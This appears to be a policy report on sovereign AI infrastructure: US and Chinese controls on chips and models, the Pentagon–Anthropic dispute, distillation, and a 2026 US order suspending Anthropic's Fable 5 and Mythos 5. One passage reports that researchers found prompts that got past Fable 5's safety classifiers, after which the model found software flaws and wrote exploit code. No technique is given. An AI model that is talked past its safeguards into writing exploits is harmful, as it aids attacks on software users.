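On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps select. The order includes an explicit statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

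Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the federal standards agency access to major models for testing before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bigger change was that officials would help choose the first users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not oppose safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", teiss reported.

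He was responding to the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI made the model available only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Tom's Hardware, unnamed sources said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. A testing centre in Lutnick's department examined the model, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission, and a White House official who replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

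In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank critical of the administration, argues that this is a licensing system in practice, though he concedes that no single step created one. He points out that OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and he infers that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind. Lutnick's call, if the sources are right, makes that more likely.

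The text of the order better supports the White House's position. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But a court can rule only if someone sues, so it would have no case to decide if a developer agreed to an informal request to avoid something worse.

The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the document by 1 August and showed it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials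 had declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit. By contrast, California's and New York's laws on frontier developers are public. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* summarises their main requirements as incident reports, whistleblower protection and public reports that include risk assessments.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Humain and G42 because, even with finished buildings and licensed chips, they could still have to wait for the newest American model under rules they have not seen.

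### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In late February and early March 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No American company had received such a designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

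The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). It won in California, where the judge described the government's record as "slim" and found in August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Justice Department lawyers had already retreated from the original ban, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reported in *ICYMI*.

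The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to pause the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

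The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Foreign governments give much the same reason for wanting compute sovereignty, except that they worry about a supplier in another country. The United States has jurisdiction over Anthropic, its data centres and the designers of its chips, but still could not get the company to accept every lawful use of its models. It could only exclude Anthropic and look for another supplier.

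The US government had another American supplier available. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. If a Saudi ministry fell out with xAI over how it could use Grok, the ministry would have to choose between another foreign developer, with its own limits, and a weaker model that the ministry could run itself.

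## How China builds AI capacity, and how the three models compare

China is the only country besides the United States with large companies at every level of the AI industry, from chips to clouds to models. Private firms train most of its best models, as in America, but the Chinese state has more say over which chips they buy and what they sell abroad. China is weakest in chips because its factories cannot yet make enough good ones to replace Nvidia's.

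### Who pays and who owns the data centres

Much of the money comes from internet companies with profitable older businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI. That averages $18 billion a year, or 8% of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. The Chinese internet companies own some of their data centres and lease others.

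The state also owns computing capacity. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, all state-controlled, run data centres and sell cloud services, and local governments have built computing centres through companies they own. The central government has put more of its money into chipmaking. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors invested 344 billion yuan ($48 billion) in the third phase of a national chip fund.

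Beijing also influences where companies build data centres. Under its 2022 "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, it chose eight regions as national computing hubs. Several are in the west and north, including Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheap. Most users live near the east coast, but that distance matters little for most inference.

Finding customers for the data centres has been harder than building them. Local officials wanted AI projects, and many of the companies that built them had little experience of running AI chips. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity and that Beijing was planning a national service to sell the surplus.

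China can have both idle chips and a shortage because developers need large clusters of good chips, and much of the surplus is in small clusters. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, China's compute is spread across many developers and tends to have a high rate of defects, which makes large training runs harder. A national sales platform can fill spare hours with inference, but it cannot turn 20 small centres with different chips into one training cluster. Software written for Nvidia chips also needs changes before it will run on Huawei's.

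Several cities also subsidise demand by giving start-ups vouchers towards their computing bills, which work much like India's hourly subsidy. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan ($84 million) of these vouchers in July 2025.

### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about a seventh as much as the B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation.

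Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei will produce

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

as much compute as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is still only 6%.

One cause is that Huawei depends on SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, which cannot buy ASML's best machines for printing circuits. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Its leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Vera Rubin fits 224 million. Tom's Hardware, citing JP Morgan, reports that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip. TSMC takes around three months for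 similar processes.

SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that a third of that capacity would yield millions of Ascend processor dies.

The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor, which come mostly from South Korea. A model's weights have to pass from memory to the processor repeatedly as the model writes an answer, so slow memory leaves a fast processor idle much of the time. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Epoch also breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by source of memory.

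| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and half have no HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model reads the user's prompt. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic, so slower memory reduces performance less.

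The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be optimistic. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

The shortage has also raised prices. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the new price the advantage is

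(13,500 / 40,000) / (2,000 / 37,255) ≈ 6.3 times,

where 13,500 and 2,000 are each chip's speed in trillions of 4-bit operations a second and $40,000 is the approximate price of a B300. The difference is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, where the B300 gives almost twice as much per dollar.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and it plans to ship a system with 8,192 by the end of 2026. Systems that large work well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which caused problems for DeepSeek when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

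Other Chinese companies add to the total. Cambricon, the best known, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, though it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese designers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. If the same ratio held in 2026 and the other chips were as fast as Huawei's, Chinese output would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's. The American total would be higher than Nvidia's because Google and Amazon have their own chips.

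Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade. With only Chinese HBM, it expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If China's memory makers expand very fast, Huawei might make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. These forecasts depend on the export controls holding, but smuggling would have to reach an implausible scale to overturn them. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's.

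### The pressure to buy Chinese chips

Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025 and Chinese designers had 41%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Before the American controls, Nvidia claimed 95%. Jensen Huang has since said that in China "we have now dropped to zero". He meant new sales, and the Nvidia chips Chinese companies already own still work.

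Both governments helped to bring this about. Washington banned the best chips, then set terms in January 2026 for selling the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations called far more powerful than any other AI chip American firms sell to China. Beijing did not let its developers buy as many as Washington allowed, and H200 shipments stalled "in regulatory limbo", as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* put it. Chinese officials have also told companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market* cites a Reuters report that China has banned foreign AI chips from all state-funded data centres.

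Some provinces offer a carrot, cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The discount is worth little next to the price of the hardware. If a chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts and power costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill saves

2 × 8,760 × $0.05 / 2 ≈ $440 a year,

or just over 1% of what Huawei charges for a 950DT. It does help to offset the extra power that less efficient chips use.

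Beijing's policy gives Chinese chip designers guaranteed customers while they improve. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, and in June *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the market for AI servers. The policy means that Chinese developers have to train models with slower chips and less mature software than their American rivals. Their work may eventually improve Huawei's software, since large users find the faults. Gulf governments could not adopt the same policy, because they have no chip designer like Huawei to protect.

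### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days by finding the first public closed model that scored as high as a given open-weight model on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

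Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither measure includes unreleased models, so the true gap between the laboratories could be longer.

Other tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro disagree. At its launch in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th on Agent Arena, which scores models on how well they handle long tasks for real users (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). That ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions and is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. A lag of three or four months is therefore a fair estimate for benchmarks but may be too short for everyday work.

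### Doing more with less compute

Efficient design partly explains how Chinese developers stay this close. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many small networks, and it sends each token to only a few of them. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion for any one token, so it needs about 1/27 of the arithmetic of a model that used them all. Attention layers relate each token to the rest of the text. Moonshot replaced some of them with sparse layers that relate each token to only a selection of the text, so long documents take less computation to process. Moonshot also built the model by training Kimi K3 further instead of starting again.

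DeepSeek had shown how much such methods can save. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the formula used earlier for Falcon 180B, that took

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

The Emirati model had needed slightly more the year before and was much weaker. But DeepSeek published most of its methods, and American developers can use them on far more chips.

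Open weights also reduce the need for compute. When a foreign company downloads Kimi and runs it on its own Nvidia chips, Moonshot does not have to supply the inference. The file is about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. One server with eight B300s can hold the compressed version, so a hospital group or a ministry could run the model, though a home computer could not. Moonshot gives up some revenue because others can sell access to its model.

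Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, until the American rule of November 2026 restricted large rentals.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, keeps the useful answers and trains the student to produce similar ones, so one expensive query can permanently improve the student.

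*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) is based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, has since spread from universities to industry, where companies sell software to automate it. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

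Distillation is legal and common in other countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. American officials had raised the issue privately in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the distillation could be intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment. In October China's commerce ministry said it opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

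The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence does not settle this. A lag of a few months would fit developers who wait for a new American model and copy it, but also competent rivals with fewer chips. The papers that Reuters found mostly describe projects to teach a model particular skills, which are far smaller than building a model like Kimi. But a company that distilled a closed model on a large scale, in violation of its terms, would be unlikely to publish a paper about it. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires a strong base model and a lot of compute.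 The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found that prominent American developers are in turn building products on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot and others invite this by publishing their weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have forbidden the use of their models that they complain about.

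### What the Chinese state can order

Developers in China must register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment. The state can also stop a company from leaving. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that the deal had been cancelled, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026).

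A Chinese developer would be far less able than Anthropic was to refuse the government's terms and fight it in court. But government orders work only when companies are able to carry them out. Officials can require a data centre to buy Huawei chips, but they could not make DeepSeek's training run succeed on them.

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed to control exports of AI technology. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing catalogue, prohibiting the export of some and requiring licences for the others. The prohibited group includes models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

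A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The size limit would cover some models that the compute limit would not. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

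The exemptions would cover most of the best-known models. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify for this exemption. Foreign customers could still use any Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Transferring ownership of the technology, or installing an unpublished model on servers abroad, would require a licence.

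The commerce ministry says one aim of the proposed export controls is to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malware on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, but it would give Beijing a new power over AI models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), officials had already discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models.

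Under the draft, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that officials may want some say before a company publishes new weights. So far they have not stopped companies from publishing them. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the draft, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later.

### Customers at home and offers abroad

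Most of the customers for Chinese compute are Chinese. The government wants AI in factories, public services and consumer devices, and a plan from August 2025 aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The American and Chinese approaches overlap, since American companies also sell to a mass market and China's Moonshot is trying to match the best models. JPMorganChase separates them too sharply when it contrasts an American bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage with a Chinese bet on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems. Still, a focus on adoption fits China's shortage of chips, because using smaller models in factories takes less compute than leading at the frontier.

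Abroad, Chinese developers compete on price and openness. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. National champions can also get the model weights, as Humain did with a MiniMax model. Under the October draft, Humain could keep doing this with published models. MiniMax would need Beijing's permission to install an unpublished model for Humain in Riyadh if the model met any of the three conditions.

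China has much less to offer in chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Huawei processors, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. BIS had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules wherever the buyer was. Huawei also cannot meet demand at home, so a foreign champion that wanted 100,000 chips would have to compete with Alibaba and ByteDance. The draft controls would make licences easier to get for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, which would bring capacity to the host country but leave a Chinese operator in charge of it.

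### The three models compared

The Gulf, European and Asian champions are variants of one strategy, but they differ enough to need separate columns.

| Question | United States | China | Gulf champions | European and Asian champions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Technology companies, investors and lenders | Internet companies, state telecoms firms and local governments | State funds and lenders, with outside investors sought | Private investors and banks, with state loans, shares or subsidies |
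| Who owns the data centres? | Cloud companies and specialist developers | Internet companies, state telecoms firms and local state companies | Humain, G42 and their partners | Private cloud companies, Mistral, universities and public bodies |
| Where do the chips come from? | American designers, with most production in Taiwan | Huawei and other Chinese designers, plus older, smuggled or rented Nvidia chips | American designers, under licence or a time-limited approval | American designers, usually without a licence |
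| Who makes the models? | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, often with open weights | American partners and Chinese open-weight developers, plus smaller local models | Mistral, LG, SK Telecom, Sarvam, Cohere and others |
| Who are the customers? | Businesses and individuals worldwide | Mostly Chinese companies, consumers and agencies | Foreign tenants and state-linked firms such as Aramco | Mostly domestic users, with Microsoft a large buyer in France |
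| What can the state order? | It can block exports and drop suppliers, subject to the courts | It can steer chip purchases, require registration and block foreign sales | It controls the site and the champion, but not the chip supply or foreign models | It can set data rules, subsidy conditions and limits on takeovers |

The main difference is that the two large powers control scarce parts of the supply chain, while the champions mostly buy them. American companies design the best chips and train the strongest models, and the US government decides who may import the chips. China's chips are weaker, but its companies make them without American permission and train models that much of the world wants to use. The Gulf states bring money, land and quick access to electricity, which are valuable but also available in places such as Norway and Texas. Mistral is the clearest exception among the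 champions because it makes its own competitive model, though it trains it on Nvidia's chips. Some smaller countries also control scarce parts, such as the Netherlands through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC, but both companies became indispensable long before any government spoke of sovereign AI.

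## Who can cut off a country's AI capacity

The companies that sell chips, software and models to a national champion can stop supplying it after its data centre opens, and their governments can order them to stop. Some cut-offs would matter within hours, while others would take years. The clearest example came in June 2026, when a US order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone.

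### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations to defend software against attack.

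At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Its other models kept working. ABC News published an Associated Press report, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), about five hours after the directive arrived.

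Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control on specific AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had covered the weights of a whole class of closed models, but BIS never enforced it.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government also had some reason to worry, because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, though no tester had done so.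 *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) suggests that Washington may have wanted to stop Fable 5 for Americans too and used export controls to do it.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and a share of its compute for testing and research. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

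### How allied governments reacted

France responded by buying a tool based on Mistral's models for its civil service, which Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June. According to Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, he said France could not rely on partners "capable of cutting off access to the Anthropic model". He also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American software firm. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force.

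Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed that relying too heavily on certain models leaves countries vulnerable. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as a defence problem because the most capable models are now used in drones and cybersecurity, Nolan reported. A European Commission spokesman told Al Jazeera that security measures should not be "discriminatory against partners". G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to the same report, republished by the Grenada Chronicle.

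Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a US government memo says no vendor should be able to cut the United States off from a model important to its security, yet Washington had just made Anthropic do that to American allies.

Some politicians overstated the immediate damage. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reported that Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. The model had been public for three days, so no hospital could have come to depend on it. Shamir expected little short-term harm because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable, was still available and European public services had not yet built much on American models.

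Cyber defenders had more reason to complain. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June, shortly before the order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

### What a domestic data centre would have changed

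Anthropic and its American cloud partners controlled the servers that held the two models, so a ministry in Paris or Riyadh would have lost access even if it owned a domestic data centre with spare Nvidia chips.

Hosting the model locally would not have preserved access either, as long as Anthropic controlled the copy, because the order applied to people wherever they were. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" and for "deemed exports" (giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States). If Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Abu Dhabi, an Emirati official there and an Emirati student in California would both have lost access.

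A model that the ministry had downloaded would have kept working, since a developer cannot recall the weights, but the ministry would have needed servers, staff and a tested installation before 12 June. For drafting documents or checking ordinary code, an open-weight model would have been a somewhat weaker substitute. On the task in the Amazon report, Anthropic's own tests suggest that Kimi K2.7 would have done about as well. ENISA, however, had no equivalent of Mythos 5, since Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

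A future order could be harder on foreigners. In June, American customers also lost access to the models, so they too had a reason to press for a quick settlement. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans, so there would be less domestic pressure to lift it.

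### How quickly each cut-off would take effect

The model is one of five points at which foreigners can interfere with a working data centre. The first time listed in the table comes from the June case, and the others are rough estimates.

| Point of control | Who could act | Time before it hurts | What the host could prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's servers | The developer or its government | Hours | A tested open-weight model on local servers |
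| Cloud management | The operator or its government | Hours | Local staff and systems that can run the site alone |
| The operator's home law | Foreign courts, police and intelligence agencies | Days to weeks, perhaps without the host knowing | A local operator, and encryption keys kept by the customer |
| Software updates | The chip vendor, other software firms or their governments | Months, or sooner if a licence expires | Stored copies and open-source software |
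| Replacement chips and parts | The vendor or its government | Months to years | Spares |

Cloud management software controls who can log in, which jobs run on which chips and who pays for them. If the operator closes a customer's account, the customer's work stops even though the chips are still running. Governments therefore increasingly demand "sovereign clouds". *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says many governments now insist on full operational control and some on majority local ownership.

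American vendors sell products to meet this demand. A Stanford HAI review of offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI found that they give countries more control over infrastructure and data. But they also deepen reliance on the vendors' products, according to CIO Dive's summary of the review. A government can test whether the vendor would still control a service by asking if local staff could run it for a month with the connection to the vendor cut.

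The law of the operator's home country is mostly a risk to confidentiality. American law enforcement agencies can use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to obtain data that American operators hold abroad. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, concludes that choosing the Frankfurt region of an American cloud offers no legal protection. The Act does not authorise anyone to shut down a service. To do that, the American government would need other powers, such as sanctions or export controls. Customers can limit what the operator is able to hand over by holding their own encryption keys. This protects stored records better than it protects AI use, because in most systems the model has to work on readable text.

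AI chips also need software from their vendor, including drivers and the libraries that translate a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. If the vendor stops sending updates, the installed versions keep working, but security flaws go unfixed and new models may not run. Software that needs periodic licence renewals could fail much sooner. The vendor is less likely to be able to switch off the chips themselves, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. Moving to AMD or Intel would be costly, according to CIO Dive, because customers build their systems around Nvidia's software.

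A ban on new chips would take the longest to matter. Suppose 5% of the chips at a site fail each year and the operator cannot replace them. After three years it still has

0.95<sup>3</sup> ≈ 86%

of its original capacity. Missing an upgrade would cost it more. An H100 does only about 40% as much arithmetic as a Blackwell Ultra chip, so a site stuck with H100s falls well behind a competitor that has replaced them one for one. An undated essay, *Sovereign AI Infrastructure Cannot Be Purchased*, puts the interval between hardware generations at two years and argues that each new one resets the buyer's dependence. That is right for a country that wants to train leading models or attract foreign tenants. A hospital system that needs a steady translation service could go on using old chips for years.

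### How much compute answers to a foreign government

Two studies estimate how widespread these dependencies are. Hawkins and colleagues counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres, and classified them using their three levels of territory, owner and chip vendor. They covered nine providers with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They took the data from the providers' websites and customer ordering pages.

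Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips. The United States (26), China (22) and the EU (27) have similar numbers of these, according to ITPro, but the split by owner is much less even. American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Even if all six European-run regions are in the EU, American or Chinese companies run at least 21 of the 27 there.

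Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* says that American chipmakers account for over 95% of the world's AI accelerators, but the study's method could not establish that figure. According to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the method records which chips are available at each location, not how many, so a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with 50,000 new ones.

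The method also leaves out private clusters such as Mistral's site near Paris, government supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany, and small local cloud companies. The study therefore makes most countries look more dependent than they are, at least for research and for customers willing to use a smaller provider.

Richardson and colleagues looked for projects of every kind outside the United States. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the original sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a total reported value of $360 billion.

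| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

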